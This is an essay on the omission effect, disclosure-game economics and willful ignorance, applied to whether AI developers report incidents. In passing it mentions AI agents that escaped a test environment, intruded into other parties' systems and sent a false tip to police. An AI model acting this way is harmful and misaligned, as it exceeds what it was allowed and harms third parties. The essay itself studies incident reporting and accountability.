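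The last row is surprising because the story tells readers exactly what Ellen wants. People who saw only her silence rated her intent to harm lower than people who saw only her lie. People judging a real event also usually see one case, with nothing to compare it with, so Jamison and colleagues give a better idea than the original study of how strangers judge a silence.

Jamison and colleagues described the row about understanding as a measure of causation, but the question was whether the character knew what the behaviour would do. Someone can know that a harm will follow and still not cause it, so this row is weak evidence about whether people think silence causes less harm. They wanted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, to find out how general the omission effect is, and pointed to one that Yeung, Yay and Feldman were working on.

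The effect extends beyond allergies and car accidents. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, tested twelve offences, including theft, cheating in an exam, littering and cannibalism, on 151 psychology students. The students rated the wrongness of each from 0 to 100 and then chose a prison sentence. They rated the omission as significantly less wrong than the act for every offence except marijuana use, where the difference was too small to be sure of.

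The gap between actions and omissions was much wider for punishment than for wrongness. When someone's behaviour led to another person falling from a ladder, the students gave an average wrongness rating of 20 for an action and 12 for an omission. The average sentences were 7.3 months and 1.2 months. For the theft of $20, the ratings were 10 and 5, and the sentences were 2.2 months and about a week.

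The order of the stories also affected the results. Students who read the omission first showed the effect for all twelve offences, but among those who read the action first, it disappeared for four: child pornography, euthanasia, littering and marijuana use. Perhaps people find it harder to excuse someone for letting something happen when they have just condemned someone else for doing it.

### The useless button

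In *The omission effect in moral cognition*, DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) gave the person who fails to help a way to record that choice. One of the three describes the story they used in a blog post, *Fun With Causality and Morality*. Someone is in a railway control room as a train heads towards a person on the track. One button would send the train onto a safe sidetrack. Another, labelled "Maintain Route", is not connected to anything, so pressing it does not change the train's path.

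Some participants judged a character who saw the danger and did nothing, while others judged one who pressed a "Maintain Route" button that had no effect. Participants thought a comparison character, who killed someone by diverting a train that would otherwise have harmed nobody, deserved about 22 years in prison. They gave about the same sentence to the character who pressed the button, but only a few years to the one who did nothing.

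The bystander and the button presser had the same opportunity to save the victim, and neither affected the train. The outcome would have been the same if either had never entered the room, so the extra two decades are hard to explain by anything the button presser caused.

DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban explain it by the evidence that the button press leaves behind. Accusing someone of wrongdoing is risky because the accused may retaliate, or their friends may take their side. An accuser is much safer if other people join in, and they are more likely to do so when they can see for themselves what happened. Omissions usually leave them little to see. A bystander accused of letting a man die can answer that she didn't notice the train, didn't understand the controls or froze in panic. Nobody can prove otherwise, so other people may not join the accuser.

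Pressing the button removes most of those excuses. It shows that the person was at the controls, saw the choice and decided to leave the train where it was. The accuser can cite the press as evidence, and everyone else can draw the same conclusion. According to Oda (2022), DeScioli and Kurzban have a broader theory that moral judgment works partly as a signal that lets bystanders coordinate on the same side of a dispute, which reduces the group's losses.

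However, participants in the button experiment were reading a story, so they faced no risk and knew for certain that the bystander had seen the danger. If a lack of evidence made them lenient, they must have been applying a habit from ordinary life, where condemning people without proof is dangerous. This is plausible, because people often carry habits into situations where those habits serve no purpose. But it makes the theory harder to test, since the habit is supposed to operate even when the reader has all the facts.

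A more immediate difficulty is that pressing a button is an action, and Spranca and colleagues had already found that people judge harm more harshly when the person responsible makes a physical movement. The useless button adds both a movement and evidence of the choice, so either might explain the extra condemnation. Pressing it might also make the character seem colder, because someone who takes the trouble to confirm that a train will hit a person appears more comfortable with the result than someone who stands there paralysed.

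An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding a camera to the control room that records the bystander reading the labels, looking at the train and walking away without pressing anything. If participants then gave her close to 22 years, the evidence of her choice would explain the harsher punishment, whereas if they still gave her a few years, the explanation would be the press itself.

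### Letting the clock run out

People also favour omissions when the choice is their own, not just when they are judging somebody else. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 48 people decided whether to treat an infection that carried a 20% risk of brain damage, when the treatment itself carried a 15% risk. Most preferred the treatment, but in 13% of the comparisons participants rated doing nothing more highly, although it was more dangerous. When the risks were reversed, they preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 2% of the comparisons.

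DeScioli suspected that some choices of this kind were strategic, and tested the idea in a game for small sums of real money. As the Association for Psychological Science explains in *People Would Rather Let Bad Things Happen Than Cause Them*, he and his colleagues thought that people were anticipating how others would judge them. In the first experiment 225 people played online, and each game went as follows:

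1. One player, the owner, receives a dollar.
2. Another player, the taker, has 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents and taking 90 cents. The amounts appear only when the timer starts.
3. If the taker lets the time run out, the computer deducts 15 cents from the dollar and gives the taker the remaining 85. The owner gets nothing.
4. In some games a third player, who has nothing to gain or lose, can then deduct up to 30 cents from the taker's earnings.

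If the taker lets the clock run out, the taker gets 85 cents instead of 90, and the owner gets nothing instead of 10 cents. A taker who cares only about money should therefore press the button for 90 cents, and one who also cares about the owner has even more reason to do so.

The researchers then ran the game again with 186 new people and added the option of taking 50 cents, in case the lack of a fair choice had distorted the results. The table shows what takers did.

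| Taker's behaviour | First experiment, no punisher | First experiment, punisher | Second experiment, no punisher | Second experiment, punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took 10 cents | 8% | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Took 50 cents | Not offered | Not offered | 32% | 17% |
| Took 90 cents | 64% | 46% | 41% | 29% |
| Let the time run out | 28% | 51% | 21% | 49% |

The possibility of punishment roughly doubled the share of takers who let the time run out, but it did not make takers more generous. In the second experiment, fewer takers split the money evenly when someone could punish them.

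The punishers were more lenient when the taker had let the time run out than when the taker had actively taken the money, much as the takers seemed to expect. In the first experiment they deducted an average of 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents and 14.4 cents for letting the time run out. They rated the wrongness of these choices 5.5 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. The owners, who had lost the money, saw no significant difference between the two. They apparently judged by what they had lost, so the leniency came from people who were not involved.

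In another version, the taker could reach the same result, 85 cents for the taker and nothing for the owner, only by openly choosing it. With a punisher present, only 15% of takers did so. Punishers deducted an average of 29.9 cents from them, almost the maximum, although both players ended up with what they would have had if the time had run out. In a repeat of this check with the 50-cent option, punishers deducted 27.4 cents for the open choice, compared with 16.2 for running out the clock.

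This comparison is nearly as informative as the one with the useless button. A taker who lets the clock run out might have been slow, distracted or confused, whereas one who selects the outcome from a list clearly chose it. The two results come from different groups of about 40 punishers each, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance differences between the groups. However, selecting an option is an action, as pressing the button is, so the comparison does not show whether the punishers were reacting to the evidence or to the act.

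The case that takers were being strategic is weaker than the case that punishers were lenient. After average deductions, takers in the first experiment who ran out the clock kept about 71 cents and those who took 90 cents kept about 69, so the omission paid slightly better. But participants had predicted a much smaller difference in punishment than there was, with deductions of 23 cents for taking 90 and 21 cents for running out the clock. If the takers shared those predictions, they would have expected to lose about three cents by waiting. They may have cared more about looking bad than about the money, in which case waiting would still have been a way to avoid condemnation.

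A more mundane explanation is that the prospect of a punisher gave takers more to think about, and 15 seconds was not long enough. The researchers' check shows that takers did not simply want the result of running out of time, but it does not measure how many ran out of time by mistake.

### Causation and intention as rival explanations

Other psychologists think the leniency comes from how people understand events in general and doesn't depend on accusers or evidence. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, propose that people see actions as more intentional than omissions and as stronger causes of what follows. Blame depends on cause and intention, so people get less blame for doing nothing.

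To test this, Cushman and Young needed cases where nobody had done anything wrong, because moral disapproval can affect how people see causes. They mention an earlier study in which people thought a driver had done more to cause a crash if he was racing home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present. So they wrote a moral and a harmless version of each pair of stories. In one moral pair, a driver rushing five sick people to hospital either knocks a climber off a cliff with a cord trailing from his car, or doesn't slow down to let a falling climber grab the cord. In the harmless version, the driver is late for the theatre and a rock takes the climber's place.

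Twenty people read each set. In the harmless stories they saw nothing wrong with either driver, but they still thought the one who hit the rock had done much more to cause its fall. On a scale from 1 (the driver very much caused it) to 7 (not at all), actions averaged 1.80 and omissions 3.79 (d = 1.40). They also thought the actions were more intentional, by a smaller margin (d = 0.94). The harmless stories involved no wrongdoing, so a dislike of wrongdoing cannot explain these differences.

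A larger online experiment with 500 people removed cause and intention in turn. In one story, a burglar fleeing from the police either knocks a barrel towards a bystander or fails to stop it falling. Some participants read that he meant to hurt the bystander and did, while others read that the harm was an accident, or that he tried to cause it and failed. The scores are averages over this story and three others that varied in the same way. When the harm was an accident, people still judged the action a little more harshly than the omission, at 2.73 against 2.41 on a seven-point scale of wrongness. When the character tried and failed, so that there was no harm, the difference disappeared and the omission scored slightly worse, at 5.15 against 4.86. This fits the idea that the omission effect depends mainly on perceived causation.

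The effect was very small in this experiment, though. When the characters in the four stories intended the harm and succeeded, actions averaged 5.68 and omissions 5.51. Cushman and Young suggest that people are harsh towards anyone who hurts others out of plain self-interest, whether by action or omission. If so, much of the leniency in other studies may depend on characters who had a respectable reason, as the driver with five sick passengers did.

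A third experiment asked some people how wrong a character had been and others how much punishment the character deserved. The gap between actions and omissions was larger for punishment, as Cushman and Young had predicted. They argue that people punish according to the harm someone causes, but judge wrongness more by what the person was trying to do. This may also explain why the students in the study of twelve offences gave such short sentences for omissions.

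The causal account is the best supported of the three for ordinary omissions, since it applies even to rocks. It explains the useless button less well, because the person who pressed it caused nothing. Cushman and Young could answer that their theory concerns perceived causes, and that pressing a button marked "Maintain Route" may look like causing the train to maintain its route. It might also be that people disapproved first, and that this led them to see a cause where there was none, as in the cocaine study.

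### Omissions that everyone could see

If people are lenient about omissions because they lack evidence, the leniency should disappear when everyone can see who failed to help. The experiments in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) come close to testing that prediction, though that was not their purpose. In total, 580 people played a game for money in fixed groups.

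The main study had 210 people play in groups of five. In each round, one player could press a red button, which gave that player 40 units of the game's currency and took 120 from a victim. Two other players could then press a green button to restore the victim's money, at a cost of 40 units, which they split if both pressed. The victim lost money only if the first player pressed the red button and neither of the other two pressed the green one. A bystander could then propose deductions of up to 30 units from anyone who had contributed to the harm, and the victim accepted or rejected the proposal. The bystander and the victim shared the cost of any punishment, which was one unit for every three deducted.

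Players punished people who had pressed the red button more than people who had failed to help, but they punished both groups substantially. The preference for punishing actions came from a substantial minority of players. Many others said it was equally fair to punish both groups, and they tended to punish accordingly.

At the end of each round, all the players learned every decision in their group, so refusals to help were as well documented as harmful acts. In some groups of judges, only a minority were still more lenient toward refusals, but on average the leniency remained. This counts against a strong form of the evidence explanation, in which lack of proof accounts for the whole omission effect. It counts less strongly against a weaker form, in which evidence is one influence among several. Players in this game also refused without pressing anything, so a refusal is more like the case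 of the imagined camera in the control room than the case of the useless button.

Handfield and colleagues also suggested that people punish actions because doing so is usually efficient. If someone drops litter on a beach, one person dropped it and everyone nearby failed to pick it up, so it is easier to punish the one than the many. To test this, they reversed the numbers, so that the harm required two people to act but only one to fail to repair it. Players moved slightly towards punishing the single person who had not helped, but the preference for punishing actions was stronger. In rounds where players set a punishment policy in advance, they were also more lenient towards people who shared a role with someone else.

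Social norms offer another explanation. Most rules forbid actions and relatively few require them, so an action is more likely than an omission to break a rule. Handfield and colleagues give the example of a plant that dies because nobody waters it. Everybody failed to water it, but if Bob had promised to, people see his failure as the cause. People blame someone much more for an omission when that person had a duty to act. If this explanation is right, people who know about the duty will not be especially lenient. The players who thought it equally fair to punish both groups largely fit this prediction.

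### What a record of the choice should change

These explanations lead to different predictions about an omission that leaves a record. Suppose a building's residents use a phone app to report gas leaks. A tenant smells gas, opens the app, taps "Not now" and goes to bed, and the leak injures a neighbour in the night. The app stores the tap and the time, but the tap has no effect on the gas. Another tenant in the same position smells gas and goes to bed without opening the app, so there is no record.

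| Explanation | What the record changes | How the recorded tenant should fare |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Others can confirm that the tenant knew and chose | Much worse, perhaps as badly as someone who loosened the pipe |
| Causation | Nothing, because the tap did not affect the gas | No worse |
| Intention | It removes doubt about what the tenant knew and decided | Worse, but only if there was doubt to begin with |
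| Social norms | Nothing, unless it shows that the tenant had a duty to report | No worse, unless the duty was in question |

The result with the useless button most directly supports the evidence explanation. But the intention explanation predicts something similar, because a record is usually the best way to find out what somebody intended. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to give people a case where they already know what the tenant was thinking, then tell them that the app also stored the tap. Under the evidence explanation, this should increase blame because other people could now see the proof, while under the intention explanation it should make no difference because nothing about the tenant's mind has changed.

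The evidence explanation also predicts that a record open to others will increase blame more than one that only the person judging can see. A private record establishes what the tenant intended, but other people can't use it to back up an accuser. None of the experiments described here has compared the two kinds of record.

A record may also be made automatically, as when an app stores every tap, or deliberately, as when a tenant writes "smelled gas, decided not to call" in a notebook. Readers of the notebook will know more about the tenant's reasons, which might be good ones. The person who pressed "Maintain Route" gave no reasons, so the participants could easily assume the worst.

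### Has anyone repeated the button result?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the button experiment, with new participants reading the same story and judging the same characters. This is a weakness for a finding from 2011, because large replication projects have since failed to reproduce many well-known results in psychology. Jamison and colleagues gave those failures as a reason for repeating the 1991 study.

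The closest follow-up, Oda's study in Japan, found the opposite. Oda tested whether the earlier result would hold in a more realistic and less serious situation, organ donation. People in Japan can record on the back of their driving licence whether they are willing to donate their organs after death. Participants read about someone who had noticed this section and was either willing or unwilling to donate, and who either recorded that decision or left the section blank. If a record makes an omission look worse, participants should have judged the person who recorded a refusal most harshly.

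The 377 participants, aged 20 to 49, rated how moral the person's choice was from −4 to 4. They gave higher ratings to people who had recorded their decision, whether it was to donate or to refuse. A person who signed a refusal was therefore rated as more moral than one who was equally unwilling but wrote nothing. The effect was modest, accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in ratings. It disappeared when Oda asked participants how they thought other people would rate the choice.

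Oda does not treat this as a refutation, and it isn't one. Participants did not think refusing to donate was wrong, and none of the average ratings was negative, so there was no condemnation for the record to increase. The stakes were also much lower than in the railway story, where an identifiable person was about to die. Oda excluded 189 other people, a third of all those who took part, for failing a comprehension check, so some of those who remained may not have followed the scenario closely either.

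Unlike the railway button, a signed refusal also lets the family know what the dead person wanted. Under the Japanese rules that Oda describes, relatives can decide on their own if nobody knows this, so an unwilling person who leaves the form blank may become a donor anyway. Signing a refusal spares relatives that decision. Participants could reasonably have approved of the record because it gave the family information they needed.

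Taken with the railway story, this suggests that the effect of a record depends on what people think of the omission. Proof that someone chose it is likely to make people harsher if they consider it wrong, but if they consider it permissible, they may give the person some credit for being open about it. These are only two studies, and they differ in country, subject and stakes, any of which could explain the different results. To test the idea properly, an experimenter would have to describe a single omission, vary whether the person had a duty to act and whether the choice was recorded, and include a record made without the person doing anything.

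## What people infer when information is withheld

Participants in the omission experiments were told that someone had kept quiet and that harm had followed. A person who finds no incident reports from an AI developer usually has to guess whether there was an incident at all. Economists have worked out that, under certain conditions, a fully rational reader should assume the worst from such silence. AI incidents do not meet most of those conditions, and people in experiments do not reason quite as the theory predicts.

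### Why silence should give everything away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument around 1980. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more a customer buys. He may withhold any of the data but cannot lie about it, perhaps because the customer can test the product. Milgrom calls this a persuasion game and meant it to cover regulated firms dealing with their regulators too. He notes that his argument is essentially the same as Grossman's.

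Suppose four AI developers had 0, 1, 2 and 3 incidents last year. Readers know these four totals but not which firm had which. Each firm knows its own total, can easily prove it, and wants readers to think it is low. If all four say nothing, readers can only assume the average of 1.5 for each. The firms with 0 and 1 did better than that, so they disclose, and readers then raise their estimate for each of the two silent firms to 2.5.

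| Firms still silent | Incidents readers assume for each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 1.5 | The firms with 0 and 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | The firm with 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Nobody |

The firm with three incidents has no reason to disclose, but readers know its total anyway. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms, because in a silent group with different totals, at least one firm has fewer incidents than the group's average and gains by disclosing. Milgrom's proof relies on the same idea. A firm can always disclose, so it stays silent only if readers think at least as well of it as it deserves. But readers who reason correctly are right on average, so they can't overrate one silent firm without underrating another, which would then disclose.

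Vague statements do not help the firm either. If a salesman reports that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom writes, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Similarly, if a developer announced "no more than two incidents", readers would assume it had had two. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports his most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a regulator can read only three of a developer's twenty test results and the developer chooses them, the regulator should likewise assume that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of the three.

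In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores the salesman's reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets this outcome aside because a buyer would be foolish to ignore precise information about the product. It is more plausible for incident reports, since a developer has little reason to publish them if nobody reads them.

If the theory held fully, governments would have much less need to require reporting, because silence would damage a firm as much as the worst possible report. Part of the case for reporting laws therefore depends on how far real conditions differ from those the theory assumes.

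### Where the conditions fail for AI incidents

The first condition to fail is that a firm can prove it has disclosed everything. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify both each piece of data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." In the example, the firms with the best news disclose first, and the best news is that there were no incidents. A developer can prove that an incident happened by publishing the logs, but to prove that none happened, it would have to open all its records to an outsider, who would then have to search them well. A firm with no incidents therefore cannot easily distinguish itself from the others, which can readily prove only bad news about themselves. Milgrom recognized this problem and suggested a model in which nobody can verify how much data the salesman has, but he did not pursue it.

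Readers can't assume that a silent firm has the worst news if disclosing is expensive or the firm may have nothing to disclose, according to the Duke University lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025). Suppose that four firms have had zero, one, two and three incidents. Each firm loses $1 million in business for every incident readers think it has had, and auditors charge $1.25 million to verify its total. If all four are silent, readers assume the average and each firm loses $1.5 million, so the firm with no incidents discloses. Readers then assume an average of two incidents for the other three. The firm with one incident would lose $2.25 million by disclosing and $2 million by staying silent, so it stays silent, as do the other two. Readers therefore overestimate the number of incidents at the firm with one and underestimate the number at the firm with three.

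The outcome also depends on what readers expect. If they had assumed from the start that silent firms had an average of 2.5 incidents, the firm with one would have saved money by disclosing. Only the firms with two and three would have stayed silent, so the assumption would have been correct. The same firms, facing the same cost of disclosure, can therefore disclose more when the public is more suspicious. For AI developers, that cost includes the legal risk of writing down what failed, which is hard to estimate and could be far larger than an auditor's fee.

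The most important failure is that firms may not know about their own incidents. Suppose four firms have searched their records and four have not. Each group contains a firm with 0, 1, 2 and 3 incidents, and readers cannot tell who has searched. Disclosure is free again. The firms that have not searched have nothing to disclose, and the searched firms with 0 and 1 incidents disclose. If the searched firms with 2 and 3 stay silent, readers will assume that each silent firm has the average for all six, which is (6 + 2 + 3) / 6 = 1.83 incidents. That is lower than either firm's total, so both stay silent and look like firms that never searched. A companion lecture from Duke University (2025) describes this as the benefit of the doubt, which lets managers with bad enough news withhold it.

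In this example, a firm gains by searching for incidents if it can keep the result private. If it doesn't search, readers assume it has 1.83 incidents. If it does, it can disclose a total of 0 or 1 and withhold a total of 2 or 3, so on average readers will assume (0 + 1 + 1.83 + 1.83) / 4, or about 1.17.

Now suppose the law requires firms to report every incident they know about, and they all obey. A firm is then silent only if it hasn't searched, and readers assume the average, 1.5. A firm that searches must report whatever it finds, which also averages 1.5, so on average it pays for the search without improving readers' opinion of it. A law that punishes firms for hiding known incidents but doesn't require them to search therefore removes one of their reasons to search, though they still have others, such as fixing the faults they would find.

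Readers should be cautious about reports as well as silence when the reporter may have only partial knowledge. In the simpler models, a manager knows either everything or nothing, and investors have reason to doubt only the managers who say nothing. This changes once managers can be partly informed, according to the same Duke lecture. An AI developer that honestly reports three incidents may have found only the kind it was looking for, as Anthropic did when its review for intrusions missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

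Confidential reports add a complication that Milgrom's game lacks. A citizen who always assumed the worst would condemn both the developers that had reported to the authority and those that had not.

### Are people suspicious enough?

Even when the conditions hold, the theory requires readers to work out why a firm might be silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had provided.

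Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their own stated beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders correctly predicted this mistake and took advantage of it.

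Suppose the four firms can disclose for free. Three in four readers make this mistake and assume a silent firm has the average of 1.5 incidents, while the rest reason correctly. The firms with 0 and 1 incidents disclose. If the firms with 2 and 3 stay silent, careful readers assume 2.5 incidents for each, and the average estimate across all readers is 1.75. The firm with 2 incidents therefore looks better by staying silent, but it would disclose if all readers were careful.

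People who repeatedly learn what senders were hiding can correct the mistake of trusting them too much. A laboratory experiment can provide this feedback within an hour. The public may learn what an AI developer withheld only months later, or never, and confidential reporting makes it even less likely that they will find out. Readers of incident reports are therefore mostly in the same position as the people Jin and colleagues found too trusting, who did not get this feedback.

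Researchers writing on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI incidents, an authority could publish how many developers filed no reports each year and how many of those were later found to have had an incident. It could also require developers to declare when they have had no incidents to report. A developer hiding an incident would then have to make a false statement that others could check.

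### A refusal that people can see

People are less forgiving when they can see that someone has declined to answer. John, Barasz and Norton (2016) ran seven experiments on this in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*. In the first, 126 participants read two people's answers to a questionnaire and chose which person they would rather date. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether the person had ever failed to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. One person had answered "frequently" and the other had ticked "Choose not to answer". According to the Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal than to hide* (2016), 64% preferred the person who had answered "frequently".

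In another experiment, participants pretended to be employers and chose between two job candidates who had been asked for their lowest exam grade. One admitted to an F, and the other declined to answer. According to *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release* (Akpan, 2016), 89% of the 178 participants hired the candidate with the F, even though the other candidate's grade could not have been lower.

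Milgrom's sceptical buyer treats silence as equal to the worst possible news. In the example of the four firms, he would judge a silent firm the same as one that admitted to three incidents. John's participants went further and preferred a candidate who admitted to the worst to one who stayed silent.

The press accounts differ on what participants thought the hidden grade was. The Los Angeles Times reports that they guessed it was higher than an F, while Akpan writes that they thought both candidates had probably failed. In both accounts, they thought the silent candidate's grade was no lower than the other candidate's, so the grade cannot explain their choice. They thought the candidate who declined to answer was less trustworthy.

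Two follow-up experiments tested whether people disliked the choice to hide information, rather than just its absence. Participants rated their interest in dating three people: one who had answered every question, one who had chosen not to answer two of them, and one who appeared to have answered everything but whose answers had been partly lost to a supposed computer glitch. Participants were most interested in the person who had answered everything and least interested in the one who had refused. As with the useless railway button, people reacted to a visible choice, although here too the person had to do something to make it visible.

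People do not seem to expect that withholding information will damage trust. Akpan reports that in John's study, 103 participants imagined they had smoked marijuana and were filling in a job application that asked about drug use. They could answer "yes" or not answer, and 70% chose not to answer, while a similar-sized group playing employers preferred applicants who said yes. The senders in the game by Jin and colleagues predicted their audience well, but they only had to predict what receivers would do with missing information. John's applicants would also have had to predict how much a refusal would damage trust. A company that stays silent on its lawyers' advice could likewise predict correctly what outsiders will believe but misjudge whether they will trust it afterwards.

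John told the Los Angeles Times that her results apply when somebody asks a direct question and expects an answer, and do not mean people should volunteer everything bad they have done. Dana Carney, a business psychologist who did not take part in the research, told Akpan that public figures can decline to discuss a private matter that the public doesn't expect them to disclose. Most AI incidents affect other people, so a developer could hardly call them private. But participants were imagining dates and job applicants, and Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* describes two Harvard Business School studies, including this one, that together suggest withholding information online affects individuals and businesses quite differently. The 64% and 89% are therefore poor guides to how the public would treat a company.

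A better opinion also doesn't always lead to better treatment. Cait Lamberton, who studies consumer behaviour, told Akpan that employers may like an applicant for being straightforward and still not hire them. Similarly, a regulator may think well of a candid developer and still fine it.

### Trusting about the facts, harsh about the person

Jin and colleagues found that people were too trusting when information was withheld, while John and colleagues found that people judged withholding more harshly than the facts could justify. Visibility explains part of the difference. Participants in the dating experiments saw that somebody had ticked a box instead of answering, next to a rival who had answered, whereas most people never notice when a company doesn't report something. But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because receivers in a disclosure game also know that the sender has information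 and has not shared it.

The two experiments also asked for different judgments, with receivers estimating the missing information and John's participants evaluating the person withholding it. The hiring experiment involved both. Participants did not assume that the hidden grade was worse than an F, but most still rejected the candidate. People can therefore underestimate how bad the hidden information is while disliking someone for hiding it.

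Lamberton told Akpan that people who know little about a stranger tend to assume the stranger resembles them, so they usually like someone more when they know less. If the public treats companies similarly and doesn't notice that information is missing, a developer with an undiscovered incident may have a good reputation that it hasn't earned.

Together, these results suggest that outsiders' reactions to a missing report depend on how much they know. If they don't know that anything happened, they have nothing to react to. If they know of an incident but not its details, they will probably imagine something milder than the truth. If they ask the developer about the incident and the developer refuses to answer, they may trust it less than if it had admitted to something bad.

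A direct question can therefore change the outcome without adding any new facts. After *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the Gemini intrusions, Google could no longer stay silent without people noticing. A regulator could do the same by regularly asking every developer whether its agents had entered anyone else's systems.

People can also unfairly judge a developer who visibly refuses to answer. The developer may be refusing because the victim has not yet fixed the vulnerability. The "Choose not to answer" box in these experiments doesn't let people give a reason, so the results don't show how much a good reason would help.

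### Coming clean or being found out

A developer that stays silent also risks someone else revealing the incident. In the experiments by John and colleagues, participants preferred people who admitted to something embarrassing over people who hid something, even after learning that the hidden fact was less unpleasant, according to the Harvard Gazette (2016). A developer that conceals a minor incident might therefore lose more trust if it is revealed than it would have by reporting it.

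In Akpan's article, Lamberton also contrasted the long, partial release of Hillary Clinton's emails with Bernie Sanders's prompt apology after his campaign improperly accessed her campaign's data, an incident the public soon forgot. The comparison fits the experiments but proves little, because the two cases differed in much more than the speed of the admission.

The example with eight firms shows how the risk of exposure affects the choice between disclosure and silence. Suppose that readers judge a firm caught hiding incidents as if it had one more than it really had, and continue to assume 1.83 incidents for any silent firm that nobody has caught. If the firm with two incidents discloses, readers will assume 2. If it stays silent, they will assume 1.83, or 3 if it is caught. It does better by disclosing when the chance of discovery is above one in seven. For the firm with three incidents,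 readers will assume 3 if it discloses, and 1.83 or 4 if it stays silent, so it does better by disclosing only when the chance of discovery is above 54%.

A moderate risk of discovery would therefore persuade the firm with a fairly bad record to come forward, but not the firm with the worst record. Both would face the same extra blame for hiding incidents, but the worst firm, with three incidents, gains much more from silence. If readers blamed firms more for hiding more, the difference between the two firms' incentives would shrink.

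### Choosing not to know

A developer can also avoid having anything to report by not investigating. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, studied whether choosing not to know protects people from punishment. They used a dictator game, in which one player's decision determines the earnings of a second player, who has no say. The dictator could choose not to find out how the decision would affect the other player. A third player then saw the decision and the resulting earnings, and could punish the dictator.

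In a dictator-game experiment by Bartling and colleagues, third parties punished dictators for an unfair result less if they had chosen not to know the consequences than if they had found out and gone ahead. When the result was not unfair, the ignorant dictators were punished more than the informed ones. The researchers conclude that willful ignorance can reduce blame for a bad outcome, but that people also punish the decision to remain ignorant, whatever the outcome.

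A developer that leaves its logs unread is taking something of a gamble. If an incident comes to light, outsiders may blame it less than if it had known, but if there was no incident, they may still criticise it for not looking. The gamble appeals most to developers that expect to find something bad, so outsiders have some reason to suspect a company that could easily look and doesn't.

Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance*, review research on this kind of suspicion. People generally blame the willfully ignorant less than those who knew, but more than those who had no chance to find out. Kirfel and colleagues propose three reasons for the extra blame:

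- **Suspected knowledge.** People infer that someone who avoids information already has a rough idea of what it would show.
- **What the person would have done.** In one experiment, a CEO launched a harmful product without knowing about its effects. Participants thought the CEO would have been more likely to launch it anyway if the ignorance was deliberate.
- **Character.** People see avoiding information as a sign of not caring about others. In one study they expected willfully ignorant defendants to steal in a game about dividing money, and unsuspecting ones to share equally.

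These inferences weaken when there is another explanation for the ignorance. Participants in one study blamed willfully ignorant people less when the information was costly to get. They also assigned less responsibility to people who had shown that they wanted to know, even if those people had failed to find out. Whether the ignorance was deliberate mattered less when an experimenter specified what the person would have done with the information.

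AI developers can reasonably claim that searching for incidents is expensive, and few people would blame a small company for not matching OpenAI's review of its old runs. But cost is a much weaker excuse for ignoring a warning from monitoring software, because an engineer can read it in a few minutes. Kirfel and colleagues begin with a similar case. Facebook said it had been unaware that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded to Congress in 2018 that it should have known. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the company's ignorance "in effect willful blindness" and thought it made things worse.

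## Where the experiments do and do not apply to AI developers

The button experiment suggests that if an AI developer leaves a visible record of deciding not to report an incident, the public will condemn the silence as harshly as an act. In *The omission effect in moral cognition*, pressing a useless button brought as much blame as killing, and the researchers concluded that people blame an omission less only if it causes nothing and leaves little or no material evidence of a choice.

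The railway story compared letting someone die with killing someone. For a developer, the equivalent comparison is between not reporting an incident and falsely telling the authority that none took place, since either way the authority does not learn of the incident. The prediction is therefore that the public would judge a documented decision to stay silent as badly as a lie to the regulator. This prediction depends on several features of the experiments that AI incidents often lack.

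### The public has to find out first

Participants in the experiments knew that somebody had failed to act and what happened next. The public may hear of an AI incident months later or never. People usually learn of the incident first, then perhaps when the developer noticed it, and only after that, if ever, of a document showing that it decided to keep quiet. Many will have lost interest by then. A silent developer therefore faces less condemnation overall than the experiments suggest.

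Once people know that a developer did not report an incident, they may judge the omission more harshly than the experiments suggest. Employees are more likely to talk to a reporter about a decision that troubled them, so the incidents that surface are not typical. A record can also make discovery more likely, since an employee can leak it and a court can order the company to produce it. The experiments could not measure this effect, because participants knew about the omission whether or not there was a record.

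### What the company knew

The bystander in the railway control room saw the train, understood the buttons and made a choice. In a company, that knowledge is often split between people. An engineer may know that an agent left its test environment, a lawyer may know the legal definition, and the executive who could approve a report may have heard only that a security problem is under review. In that case, none of them has made the choice the bystander made.

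A developer that never noticed an incident made no decision about reporting it, so it has none to record. If its staff noticed the incident but doubted that it was reportable, an honest record would include that doubt, whereas pressing a button marked "Maintain Route" expressed none. In either case, people would probably judge the developer more leniently than the person who pressed the button.

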